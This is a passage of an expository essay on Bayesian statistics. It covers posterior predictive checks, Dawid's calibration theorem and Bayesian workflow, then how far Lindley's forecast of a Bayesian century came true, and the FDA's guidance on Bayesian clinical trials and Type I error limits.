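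Gelman (2014) recalled coming to the idea through a practical problem, when he needed a comparison distribution for a chi-squared statistic and averaged over the posterior to get one. Rubin, his thesis adviser, pointed out the link to his own 1984 paper. Several journals rejected the article that followed before it appeared as *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996). The article extended the check to measures of misfit that depend on the unknown parameters as well as the data.

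Gelman and Shalizi added a philosophy of science that draws heavily on Karl Popper. On their account, Bayesian inference works out what a model implies, and a check can then refute the model. They treat the prior as an assumption that a statistician can test along with the likelihood. They doubt that the prior could express a statistician's beliefs, since most statisticians think their models are false and would have to give every parameter value a probability of zero. They compare it to the penalties that non-Bayesians use to keep estimates stable.

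A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this view "falsificationist Bayesianism". Gelman considers it close to Mayo's frequentist philosophy, in which a hypothesis earns support by passing tests that would probably have exposed any errors. The contributor finds this intriguing because neither Mayo nor Shalizi favours Bayesian methods.

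Gelman and Shalizi's account fits the election research well, but Savage's reason for using Bayes' theorem does not carry over to it, because that reason applies only to a person's own beliefs. If the prior does not express those beliefs, the case for using the theorem has to rest on how good the resulting estimates and predictions are.

### What a coherent forecaster must expect

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which she gave rain a probability of 30%. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run. Suppose she forecasts each day's weather from a single probability distribution and knows all past results. A critic chooses test days by any rule that uses only information available before each day. If the rule chooses infinitely many days, she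 must be certain, with probability one, that the gap between her average forecast for those days and the proportion that are wet will shrink to zero.

Dawid's proof treats the forecaster's errors as winnings from fair bets. Each day's error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus her forecast, and under her own probabilities its expected value is zero whatever has happened before. Dawid divides the nth selected error by n and adds up the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, so the sum converges with probability one, which implies that the average error tends to zero. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed related theorems and found that a forecaster who knows all earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated, but that one who doesn't know them expects this only under further conditions.

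The 20 days of weather show how the expectation can fail. Under the independence model, the forecaster uses the rule for Pólya's urn, (r + 1)/(n + 2). Her forecasts for the nine days that followed a wet day averaged 0.42, but it rained on eight of them. If this went on for years, most people would conclude that her model was wrong, yet she had given such a record zero probability.

Dawid showed that a Bayesian forecaster is incoherent if she adjusts her later forecasts to correct for poor calibration in the earlier ones. Suppose she gives a median for each day's temperature, and 80% of temperatures turn out higher. Her distribution gives each temperature an even chance of exceeding its median regardless of the earlier temperatures, so the record gives her no reason to raise the next median. If she raises it anyway, she has abandoned her distribution instead of conditioning on the data.

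Dawid thought a person should not give zero probability to something that could easily happen, and he wrote that the result had shaken his confidence that coherence applies universally. He advised forecasters to treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would the output of a computer program, and cited Box for a similar view. But he admitted that nothing guarantees that an incoherent revision will improve the forecasts.

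In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem and did not find the forecaster's certainty unreasonable. That certainty concerns the infinitely distant future, and no finite record contradicts it. He asked why a forecaster with a complete distribution should change anything now, since she has already stated how she would respond to every possible record. But he said nobody could specify such a distribution in practice, because it would have to anticipate every future discovery about the weather. This seems to concede the point that matters for applied work. Real forecasters have only a rough substitute for the ideal distribution, and they can learn from a failed check that the substitute is poor.

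Dawid had left open whether some coherent distribution could reflect its own forecasting record and so never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved that none exists. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects calibration as a standard, on the ground that limiting frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any event.

### Using the data twice

Critics object that a posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Fitting moves the model toward the data, so the p-values tend to be conservative, with small ones too rare when the model is true. In the rain example, a standard test is based on only the 184,756 ways of ordering 10 wet and 10 dry days. Of these, 182 have 3 switches or fewer, which gives a p-value of 0.001 instead of the posterior predictive check's 0.008. The most extreme case is the check on the number of wet days, which the model could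 hardly ever fail.

In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), Gelman replied that there is no calibration problem, because the p-value is the probability that replicated data will be more extreme than the real data. He asked whether the goal is to reject a model with a specified probability or to explore how it fails to fit the data, and he prefers graphs to p-values. This is a good answer for someone who plans to improve her model, but it doesn't provide a false alarm rate for someone who needs one.

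Revising a model after it fails a check raises a harder problem. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025), in *Statistical Workflow*, concede that a statistician who expands her model until it fits in effect excludes legitimate but unlikely data patterns. The forecaster's 0.81 has this weakness because runs in the same 20 days led her to adopt the second model, which she then treated as certain. Gelman and colleagues prefer to embed the candidate models in a larger one, average their predictions or use them all.

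### Whether a larger model could absorb the revision

A defender of coherence can reply that the forecaster should have allowed for persistent weather from the start. Suppose she had given the independence model a prior probability of 0.95 and the persistence model 0.05. Her 20 days of data are about 100 times as probable under the persistence model, so its posterior probability is 0.84. Averaged over both models, her probability of rain tomorrow is 0.76. This is lower than the persistence model's 0.81 because it allows for the possibility that the runs were a coincidence, and she reaches it without a separate check.

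This is the better procedure when she can list the alternatives in advance, and any competent forecaster would have thought of persistence. It does not help with an alternative that nobody has considered. If she adds the persistence model only after seeing the runs, she has to choose its prior probability knowing what posterior it will produce. A prior of 0.05, for instance, gives a posterior of 0.84, and a prior of 0.01 gives 0.50. Gelman and Shalizi also reject reserving some probability for "none of the above". Even if someone could calculate the probability of the data under that hypothesis, they write, including it would generally change the posterior substantially.

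Lindley would have kept the old model until someone supplied an alternative that made the data more probable. Gelman and Shalizi point to physics at the start of the twentieth century, when Newtonian theory was clearly in serious trouble before relativity and quantum mechanics existed. The two positions are closer than they look, because a physicist could distrust Newton's theory and still compute with it. But the example shows that scientists can have good reason to search for a new model before they can state one.

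### When every candidate is false

Gelman and Shalizi say that in social science every model in use is false. The posterior then concentrates on the parameter values whose predictions are closest to the true distribution. If q is the true probability of an observation and p(x | θ) the model's, the distance is

d(θ) = average of log(q(x) / p(x | θ)),

where the average is over data from q. After n independent observations, the posterior is roughly proportional to the prior multiplied by e^(−n·d(θ)).

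This is why the buyer who allows only for defect rates of 10% and 40% settles on 40% when the true rate is 25%. The distance from the true rate is 0.092 for 10% and 0.050 for 40%. If the parts are worth buying at any defect rate below 30%, she will reject a batch that she should accept. If the true rate were about 22.6%, the two distances would be equal, and as data accumulated she would swing forever between being nearly certain of 10% and nearly certain of 40%.

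Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, proposed updating a prior through a loss function instead of a likelihood. The statistician no longer tries to learn which model is true. As *A Robust Bayesian Exponentially Tilted Empirical Likelihood Method* (2018) explains, her target is the value of θ with the smallest expected loss under the unknown true distribution. The rule is

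posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp(−w · Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ)),

where ℓ is the loss from using θ when the observation is xᵢ, and w sets the weight of the data against the prior. This posterior minimizes the sum of two penalties, one for the expected loss on the data, weighted by w, and one for departing from the prior. If ℓ is minus the log-likelihood and w is 1, the rule is Bayes' theorem.

Suppose five patients stay in hospital for 2, 3, 3, 4 and 30 days. A planner wants the single figure with the smallest average absolute error, and initially considers 3 and 5 days equally plausible. The absolute errors total 29 days for 3 and 33 days for 5, so with a loss weight of w = 1 she favours 3 by e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1. Under a normal model with a standard deviation of one day, she would favour 5 by e⁴⁴ to 1, entirely because of the 30-day stay.

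The method's weak point is the weight w. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) points out that probabilities have to sum to one, whereas a loss can be on any scale. If the planner measured the stays in hours and kept w = 1, her odds would rise from e⁴ to e⁹⁶. With w = 0.1 and stays in days, they would be only 1.5 to 1. *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019) applies the same rule to predicted quantities instead of parameters, and it also has a constant that sets the relative influence of prior and loss. So the method restores the loss function that most Bayesian analyses omit, but the statistician still has to choose the weight.

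### Bayesian workflow

Gelman and his colleagues now describe model building as a workflow in which a statistician fits a series of models and experiments on them with simulated data. *Statistical Workflow* gives the example of 20 rats that each received one of four doses of a toxin. Gelman and his colleagues fitted a curve relating the dose to the chance of death, with a flat prior on its slope. The fit looked good, and the estimated slope was 10.5. They then simulated new experiments from the fitted curve and tried to recover the slope. In one simulation, no rats died at the two lowest doses and all died at the highest, so the data could not rule out an infinitely steep curve and the computation failed. They switched to a weakly informative prior that also required the slope to be positive, and the estimate from the real data fell to 6.4.

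A strictly coherent person would have settled her prior before the experiment and kept it. Gelman and colleagues changed theirs because of a fault that appeared only in simulated data. This was clearly sensible, since nobody had believed the flat prior. They call their applied workflow "not fully Bayesian" because they do not assume they have listed all possible models. They also do not usually think it makes sense to compute the probabilities of the models they have listed.

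CRC Press has published a book on the subject, *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026). In the blog post *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book from Bin Yu, David Spiegelhalter* (2026), Gelman says that it makes more use of informative priors than his earlier textbook, partly because researchers often know about as much before an experiment as they learn from it. He also restates the earlier book's view that "Bayesian methods are not the product of a philosophical stance" but a way to connect models and data. Only one of the new book's 16 case studies mentions decision analysis in its title.

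## Lindley's forecast of a Bayesian century and the measured use of Bayesian methods

Lindley expected Bayesian methods and the philosophy behind them to spread together. He spoke about "a Bayesian 21st century" at a conference in Canada in 1974, and the talk was published in the *Proceedings of the Conference on Directions for Mathematical Statistics* (1975). De Finetti had dated the change to 2020. Arjas (2011), in *On Future Directions in Statistical Methodologies*, credited the forecast to both men and thought the statistical world would not be Bayesian by 2020, and probably not even by 2050.

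### What Lindley expected

Lindley expected people to compute posteriors, to treat probability as personal belief, and to make decisions by maximizing expected utility. Any one of these could happen without the others.

Lindley wanted posterior distributions to replace significance tests and confidence intervals, and said of these older methods, "Let them die". His department at University College London was working towards a Bayesian programme with only one course on the older methods, taught for reasons of history and communication.

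He regarded the measurement of belief as an open research problem and wanted to know whether people could learn to state good probabilities by practising with a scoring rule like de Finetti's.

He also held that the only purpose of an inference is its potential use in a decision, so people would need utilities as well. Suppose a patient in middling health can have an operation that will either restore her to good health, with utility 1, or leave her in bad health, with utility 0. If she would accept at most a 20% risk of bad health, her present health has a utility of 0.8. Lindley wanted judges to use such numbers too, and proposed setting fines in units of utility so that a rich man would pay more for a parking offence than a poor student.

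Much of Lindley's forecast was advice more than prediction. He even suggested that statisticians stop research for two years so they could read both volumes of de Finetti's book on probability.

### Efron's answer

Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford University, explained the slow progress of Bayesian methods in *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?* (1986). In passages that Arjas quotes, he said one big reason was that Fisher's theory is automatic. Fisher's method of maximum likelihood picks the parameter value that makes the data most probable. An experienced statistician can apply it without much thought about the particular problem and will seldom go far wrong, whereas a Bayesian has to think hard about each problem to apply her theory well. Efron added that frequentists had gained the stronger claim to scientific objectivity.

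Lindley had already conceded part of this in 1978, when he wrote that scientists would not adopt the new ideas until they could analyse a simple table coherently as easily as they could incoherently. He was less conciliatory about Efron's paper, complaining that one example was "full of Greek letters, as if this unusual alphabet was a repository of truth" (quoted in *The Efron transition?*, a 2017 post on Gelman's blog).

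The two men agreed that Bayesian analysis takes thought, but Lindley considered this an advantage. Suppose an object lands a particular way up in seven of ten tosses. The usual estimate of the chance that it lands that way up is 0.70, whatever the object. Lindley's priors would give 0.64 for a drawing pin, about which he knew little, and 0.51 for a coin. In his 1974 talk he predicted that Bayesian software would be harder to use than the packages of the day, because users would have to think about what their data described.

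### How simulation made posteriors easy to compute

The hard part of applying Bayes' theorem is computing the divisor, a total over all parameter values. The buyer with two kinds of batch has only two products to add. But a hierarchical model of 20 hospitals has 22 unknowns (the 20 success rates and the average and spread of their common distribution). A program that tried just ten values of each would have to add 10²² products. Until about 1990, most Bayesians therefore kept to small problems or to priors that let them find the answer by algebra.

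Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the sum by having a program move at random among parameter values, following a rule that makes it spend time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. In the oldest version, which physicists published in 1953, the program proposes a random new value at each step. It always moves there if the posterior is higher at the new value. If the posterior is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new height to the old, and otherwise stays where it is.

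Suppose 3 of 10 parts are defective and the prior for the defect rate θ is uniform. The posterior is then proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁷, which is 0.44 times as high at 0.5 as at 0.3. When the program proposes a move from 0.3 to 0.5, it accepts 44% of the time, and it always accepts the reverse move. In the long run it spends about 2.3 times as long near 0.3 as near 0.5, which is the ratio of the posterior heights. The posterior's unknown normalizing constant cancels from this ratio, so the program doesn't need to calculate it. The average of the values it visits approaches the posterior mean, 0.33.

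In 1990 Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith, a former doctoral student in Lindley's department, showed statisticians how widely they could use a version called Gibbs sampling. It updates one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. In the hospital model, this replaces one very hard calculation with many easy ones. Free programs such as WinBUGS and JAGS later let users write down a model and leave the sampling to the computer. Arjas called computation the driving force behind the growth of Bayesian statistics. Gelman and Vehtari (2020) listed Bayesian multilevel models and general-purpose computing algorithms among the eight most important statistical ideas of the past half century.

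Most users of statistics were slow to adopt Bayesian methods. Moore argued in *Bayes for Beginners?* (1997) that it was premature to teach Bayesian inference in a first course, partly because surveys suggested that few people used it. In a 1996 lecture, published as *R. A. Fisher in the 21st Century* (1998), Efron was still asking how far Fisher's ideas would dominate the next century.

### Counts in psychology and linguistics

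In 2011 the psychologist John Kruschke wrote that the new century was becoming Bayesian, as Lindley had forecast. Van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Bayesian Articles in Psychology* (2017), tested this by searching a large database for psychology articles from 1990 to 2015 with Bayesian terms in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 1,579 articles, and both their number and their share of all psychology articles had risen. But relatively few of the articles used Bayesian methods to analyse data about a psychological question.

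| Kind of article | Number |
|---|---|
| Bayesian models of how people perceive, learn or reason | 631 |
| Technical papers and simulation studies on regression-type models | 406 |
| Regression-type analyses of real data to answer a substantive question | 204 |
| Tutorials, commentaries and meta-analyses | 130 |
| Other uses, such as Bayesian networks | 208 |

About one in eight of the articles is an analysis of real data. The earliest two appeared in 2000, and both used Bayesian statistics to get round computing problems with complex models. This supports the view that simulation made Bayesian methods practical, but it also shows that psychologists could adopt them without changing their philosophy of statistics.

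*A Methodological Metamorphosis* gives a more recent count with a stronger design. The researchers coded the full texts of 15,634 empirical articles published in six leading psychology journals between 2004 and 2024, with language models assisting in half of the coding. Virtually no articles reported a Bayesian analysis from 2004 to 2012, but 26% did in 2024. Because the researchers used full texts, this result does not depend on authors putting "Bayesian" in the abstract. However, the journals differed considerably and may not represent psychology as a whole. An article that reports one Bayesian analysis may still rely mainly on ordinary significance tests.

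The increase came more than 20 years after Gelfand and Smith's paper, so faster computation cannot be the whole explanation. Preregistration and open data also rose from almost nothing in the same journals after 2012. By 2024, 40% of articles included a preregistration (a plan recorded before the analysis) and 73% provided open data. Psychologists seem to have taken up Bayesian analysis as one of several reforms, at a time when many published findings had failed to replicate.

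Linguistics shows a similar pattern. Levshina (2025), in *A Bayesian dawn in linguistics*, surveyed articles from several journals and concluded that Bayesian regression had gone from fringe to fairly mainstream in five years. She attributes this mainly to easier software and the replication crisis in neighbouring fields. The two came at about the same time, so we cannot tell from article counts how much each contributed.

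Efron's explanation fits this history fairly well. Bayesian methods spread once software made them nearly as automatic as Fisher's, with default priors replacing the thought Lindley had wanted from users.

Another recent count supports Lindley's forecast less than its main figures suggest. In *Bayesian versus Frequentist approaches in Psychometrics*, Zagaria and Lombardi (2024) searched a psychology database for papers published from 1964 to 2023. In the broad field of psychometrics, Bayesian keywords matched 3.42% of papers from the last five years and frequentist keywords 3.95%, but about 93% of the papers matched neither list. Many of those probably used frequentist methods without saying so, since authors rarely call an ordinary regression frequentist. The search also could not handle the term "p value", and it counted any paper that compared the two approaches as Bayesian only. Zagaria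 and Lombardi acknowledge that they may have underestimated frequentist work, and think it probably still predominates in psychology at large.

Their results are more informative about the order in which Bayesian methods spread. Bayesian papers first outnumbered frequentist ones in the specialist *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* in 2009–2013 and in the wider category of statistics and mathematics in 2019–2023, but have not yet done so in psychometrics as a whole. A bias in the keywords could shift all these dates but is less likely to explain why the specialist journal came first.

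### A larger slice of a much larger pie

Gelman argued in 2025 that Bayesian work had grown greatly over the previous 20 years but had become a smaller share of statistics and machine learning, which had grown even faster. He put "Peak Bayes" at around 2010, after which the methods became part of the background. This was his impression as an expert, and he gave no counts to support it.

Gelman's account is compatible with the rise in psychology, because excitement among specialists could have peaked in 2010 just as psychologists were about to start using Bayesian methods. He was describing a field in which machine learning had expanded enormously, whereas the journal counts cover scientists who had previously used hardly any of these methods. If the methods have become routine, authors may also stop putting "Bayesian" in their titles, and keyword searches will then miss some of the papers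 that use them.

The computing of posteriors has spread, as Lindley predicted, but less than he expected. Bayesian analysis is now an ordinary option in many fields, unlike in 1974, but the older methods are still in use. Wasserman (2008), in *Why isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, judged that frequentist thinking still dominated statistics, though Bayesian thinking was much more prevalent in machine learning. Even in the six psychology journals, about three-quarters of the articles in 2024 reported no Bayesian analysis, four years after de Finetti's date of 2020.

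### Whether users treat probability as belief

De Finetti warned that the use of Bayesian methods would be a poor sign of agreement with him. In *Bayesianism* (1974), he separated the Bayesian standpoint, which treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, from Bayesian techniques. He complained that statisticians often applied the techniques with standardized models and priors instead of anyone's true opinion. Used this way, he thought, the techniques were no more trustworthy than any other statistical tool. Few analysts elicit their priors, so much of the growth in Bayesian methods since 1990 reflects use of the techniques alone.

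In an obituary of Lindley for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Kevin McConway wrote that the forecast of a Bayesian century had in some ways come true, partly because of powerful computing. Lindley generally approved of the computational work, but in 1990 he wrote that many participants at one of the regular Bayesian meetings he had helped to found "did not seem to me fully to appreciate the Bayesian philosophy". Some leading Bayesians understand that philosophy and reject it, as Gelman and Shalizi do when they treat a prior as a testable assumption.

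Arjas thinks p-values are enormously popular because most non-statisticians mistake them for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, given the data. If he is right, many scientists already want the kind of posterior probability Lindley offered and believe they have one. But they also believe it comes from the data alone, so they have not accepted that it depends on a personal opinion.

Article counts can mislead in both directions. They include a psychologist who runs a Bayesian program with its default prior, whatever she thinks a probability is, and they miss a scientist who sensibly revises her confidence in a theory without writing down numbers. De Finetti said that most applications of the Bayesian standpoint are of this second kind. To learn what authors believe, a researcher would have to ask them whose opinion their priors express and whether they would bet on their posteriors.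 The indirect evidence suggests that Lindley's view of probability spread much less than his methods.

### Whether anyone maximizes expected utility

The evidence that scientists choose by expected utility is weaker still. Van de Schoot and colleagues had no category for decision analysis when they classified 1,579 articles, though some of the articles may contain it. Gelman and Vehtari list adaptive decision analysis among their eight ideas, so research on decisions has continued. But their list does not measure how often scientists state a utility when they analyse data, and the textbooks and case studies suggest that they rarely do.

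Lindley complained that psychologists wasted their time finding out how people make decisions when they could be teaching people to maximize expected utility. Psychologists kept studying how people think, and many adopted Bayes' theorem to do so. Two-fifths of the articles in the review concern Bayesian models of the mind. These models describe how people might reason, and psychologists can use them without applying Bayesian methods to their own data.

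Journal articles also leave out most decisions. They usually end with an estimate or a test, and someone else in a clinic or a firm later decides what to do about it. By Lindley's standard these analyses are unfinished, because he saw no purpose in inference apart from decisions. Even a complete record of the later choices might not show whether people were maximizing expected utility, since a buyer who merely follows her firm's manual may make the same choices as someone who is.

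## Clinical trials: why regulators ask for error rates

Both kinds of mistake in drug approval bring serious losses. If a regulator approves a useless drug, patients suffer side effects for nothing, and if it rejects a good one, they go without treatment. Wald's theory seems well suited to this decision, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts abroad rarely write down a loss function or a prior. They usually ask that a trial have at most a 2.5% chance of success if the drug does not work.

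### How 2.5% became the standard

In 1962 the US Congress required firms to provide substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled investigations, that a new drug works. The law did not name a significance level, and regulators followed the convention that Fisher had started.

Regulators later agreed on a common text. According to Lewis (1999), in *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials (ICH E9)*, the International Conference on Harmonisation, which brings together regulators and drug companies, decided in 1995 to add a guideline on statistics that would build on an existing European one. The guideline, known as E9, came into operation in Europe in September 1998, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), and the FDA published it the same month.

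The FDA's version of *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* gives the conventional Type I error rate as 5% or less and the conventional Type II error rate as 10% to 20%. The 5% is for a two-sided test, which can find the drug better or worse than the comparison treatment. For a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit, E9 recommends half that rate, 2.5%.

Under E9, other error rates may be acceptable, and the choice may depend on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand and on the intended impact of the results. E9 also allows Bayesian methods if the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions are robust. This flexibility has changed little in practice. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) reports that frequentist trials almost always keep the Type I error rate at or below 2.5% across all their primary and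 secondary measures.

The share of successful trials that are false alarms depends on how many of the tested drugs work, not just on the limit. If half of them work and each trial has 90% power, about 2.7% of the successes come from drugs that don't work. If only one in ten works, the figure is 20%. A regulator who wants to control this share needs an estimate of how many tested drugs work, which amounts to a prior.

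### How often trials use Bayesian methods

Cancer research should suit Bayesian methods, because patients are often few and treatments scarce. Lopez-Rey, Carot-Sans and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Bayesian approaches in oncology clinical trials*, searched a public registry for trials from 2004 to 2024. They found that 640 of 84,850 cancer trials (0.75%) used Bayesian methods. Half of the 640 started in the last five years, but the total number of cancer trials also grew, and the Bayesian share has stayed roughly constant since 2011.

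About half of the Bayesian trials used Bayesian methods to find a suitable dose. Only 23 were in the confirmatory phases, which provide the main evidence for approval. The search may have missed trials whose records don't mention Bayesian terms, but even a share several times higher would be small.

In *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials*, Turner, Tweed and colleagues (2026) searched across all fields of medicine and found 69 confirmatory trials with a Bayesian primary analysis in papers published from 2019 to 2024. The yearly number rose from 7 to 15, and many of those from 2021 and 2022 concerned COVID-19. Of the 69 trials, 46 had only not-for-profit funding and 20 tested psychological, educational or behavioural treatments, so many were probably not meant to win approval for a company's product.

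| Reason for a Bayesian analysis | Trials (of the 57 that gave reasons) |
|---|---|
| To state the probability that a treatment is better | 28 |
| To adapt the design or stop flexibly | 27 |
| To borrow information | 9 |
| To solve computing problems | 7 |
| To handle missing data | 2 |

Few of these trials used a prior to express existing knowledge. Among those that described their priors clearly, 75% used vague or weakly informative priors for every parameter. Seven trials had an informative prior for the treatment effect. Only one, a trial of HIV treatment, built a prior from elicited opinions. Clinicians judged how much the drug's effect in the youngest children might differ from its effect in older ones.

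### Calibrating a Bayesian trial to the error limit

The FDA's 2026 guidance describes three ways to decide whether a Bayesian trial has succeeded. The most conservative is to calibrate the success criterion so that the Type I error rate stays at 2.5%.

In the simplest case, a Bayesian trial calibrated in this way is the usual test under another name. Suppose a trial estimates that a drug lowers blood pressure by d̂ units, with a normal error of known standard deviation s. If the prior for the true effect d is flat, the posterior is normal with mean d̂ and standard deviation s, so

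P(d > 0 | data) = Φ(d̂/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Since Φ(1.96) = 0.975, the posterior probability of benefit reaches 0.975 exactly when the estimate is 1.96 standard errors above zero. The usual one-sided test at the 2.5% level has the same cut-off. A sponsor who uses this prior and this threshold has changed the wording of the result but not the rule for approval.

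The match fails if the investigators analyse the data several times and stop at the first success, because repeated looks raise the Type I error rate. To bring the rate back to 2.5%, they must raise the threshold for the posterior probability above 0.975, and they usually find the new threshold by simulating thousands of trials of a drug that has no effect. Investigators in PRINCIPLE, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments, set their thresholds by simulation and required a posterior probability above 0.99 before declaring that a treatment sped up recovery.

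### Borrowing from earlier trials

The FDA also allows a sponsor to interpret the posterior probability directly, provided the prior accurately summarizes what people knew before the trial. If the probability of benefit is 0.98, the regulator asks whether a 2% chance that the drug does not work is small enough in the circumstances. The usual error limit may be inappropriate under this approach, particularly if the prior includes data from earlier trials.

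Suppose s is 2.5 in the new trial, and a smaller earlier trial of the same drug estimated a reduction of 5 units with a standard error of 4. The sponsor turns the earlier result into a normal prior and requires a posterior probability of 0.975.

| Use of the earlier trial | Smallest new estimate that succeeds | Type I error rate of the new trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 2.5% |
| Each earlier patient counts as half a patient | 4.4 | 4.0% |
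| Full weight | 3.8 | 6.3% |

If the new trial finds a reduction of 4 units, the drug succeeds with full borrowing but fails without it. The sponsor could return the Type I error rate to 2.5% by requiring a posterior probability of 0.990. But the smallest successful estimate would then return to 4.9, so the earlier trial would have no effect on the verdict. For a simple design like this one, a regulator therefore cannot both insist on the usual error limit in the new trial and let earlier evidence make approval easier.

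The FDA's example of borrowing is Rebyota, a product made from donated stool that prevents repeated infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. Its confirmatory trial was randomized and double-blind, and the primary analysis used a Bayesian model that included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial. The FDA accepted this analysis as support for effectiveness and approved Rebyota in 2022.

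BIOSTEMI, a trial that Turner and colleagues describe, compared two kinds of stents, tubes that hold an artery open, in people who had just had a heart attack. By borrowing data on similar patients from an earlier trial, the investigators reduced the number of patients they needed per group from 1,111 to 625. Their prior gave half its weight to the earlier results and half to a vague prior, so the analysis would borrow less if the two trials disagreed. The posterior probability that the newer stent was better was 99.8%, compared with 98.5% without borrowing.

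In both examples the prior came from data. The FDA wants sponsors to agree on the prior with the agency in advance. It also wants them to set rules for choosing earlier studies before they search for them, so that they cannot pick the favourable ones. It allows sponsors to use formal elicitation from experts to help decide how much to borrow, but asks them to consult the agency first. De Finetti's theory lets a person hold any coherent opinion, but a sponsor has to defend its prior to an agency that may disagree.

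### Minimizing expected loss, and the state of the draft

The guidance also lets a sponsor choose the success criterion that minimizes expected loss. The loss function can cover the harm from approving an ineffective drug, the harm from rejecting an effective one, and side effects. Savage's theory requires this rule, but the FDA gives it only a short passage, with no example and no suggested losses.

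The FDA gave practical reasons for its guidance on Bayesian methods. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said in the announcement that these methods help with the high cost and long timelines of drug development. The agency had also promised the industry such guidance in an agreement on user fees. It released the guidance on 9 January 2026 with a 60-day comment period (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA issues guidance on use of Bayesian methods to support drug development*).

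The FDA's short summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), states that the guidance was still a draft in May 2026. Even a final version would only make recommendations. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, quotes an early response written for the medical journal *JAMA*. That commentary welcomed the FDA's description of a prior as information from before the study instead of a subjective belief. It also noted that planners of ordinary trials already use prior information to choose a sample size.

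### An error limit that depends on the disease

Economists have worked out what minimizing expected loss might mean for drug approval. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, considered a drug that either has a fixed benefit or has no benefit and harmful side effects. Let p be the prior probability that it works, c₁ the loss per patient from approving a useless drug, and c₂ the loss per patient from rejecting one that works. For a trial of given size, the expected loss is lowest if the regulator approves the drug whenever

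P(data | works) / P(data | useless) ≥ (1 − p)c₁ / (p·c₂).

They set p at one half and c₂ at the severity of the disease. To calculate severity, they added the deaths from the disease to the years people lived with disability because of it, then divided by the number of people affected. Applying the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general gave a c₁ of 0.07.

Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so the threshold is 0.07/0.71, or about 0.1. The regulator should approve the drug unless the data favour "useless" by more than about 10 to 1. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, the data must favour "works" by at least 1.4 to 1.

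Montazerhodjat and Lo chose the size of the trial at the same time. A larger trial reduces the chance of error but exposes more patients to a drug that may be useless and delays one that may work.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.15 | 1,905 | 4.3% |
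| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease would make a conventional trial, with a 2.5% Type I error rate and 90% power, the best choice. The disease would have a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. All 25 leading causes of death they studied are more severe than that.

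The direction of these results is more convincing than the numbers. Wrongly rejecting a drug does more harm when the disease is deadly and has no good treatments, so the regulator should tolerate more false approvals. But the figure of 27.9% depends heavily on the prior assumption that a drug is as likely to work as not. If only one drug in ten for pancreatic cancer works, the best rate for a trial of the same size falls to about 8.5%. The calculation also assumes that every useless drug does the same harm, although cancer drugs differ greatly in toxicity.

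The calculation also leaves out how firms would respond. Suppose a trial costs 50 million dollars and approval is worth 500 million. A firm that knows its drug is useless can expect 12.5 million from a trial with a 2.5% Type I error rate, which is less than the trial costs. At 27.9% it can expect about 140 million. More useless drugs would enter trials, and the prior probability that a tested drug works would fall below the one half used to calculate the limit.

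### Lock-in or opposed interests

Regulators may keep a single error limit, which a theory of rational choice would vary, because of lock-in. A practice is locked in when it survives because it is hard to change, even if another would serve people better. Turner and colleagues note that most trial statisticians have more training and experience in frequentist methods than in Bayesian ones. A firm about to spend heavily on a confirmatory trial also has good reason to choose an analysis that the regulator has accepted many times. Lopez-Rey and colleagues suggest that the low uptake of Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials may reflect this caution.

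The rival answer is that the sponsor and the regulator have opposed interests. A sponsor profits from approval, so it has reason to report an optimistic prior. De Finetti's scoring rule would give it reason to report honestly only if the penalty for a bad forecast were comparable to the value of approval. An error limit avoids this problem because it holds whatever either side believes. The economist Aleksey Tetenov argued in 2016 that it can also deter firms from testing drugs they know to be useless.

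E9 fits this second account. It sets a conventional limit on Type I errors but treats a low Type II error rate as in the sponsor's own interest. A firm with a promising drug will usually pay for a trial large enough to show that it works, so the regulator can concentrate on false approvals. This reasoning is less reassuring for rare diseases, where the market may be too small to cover the cost of a large trial.

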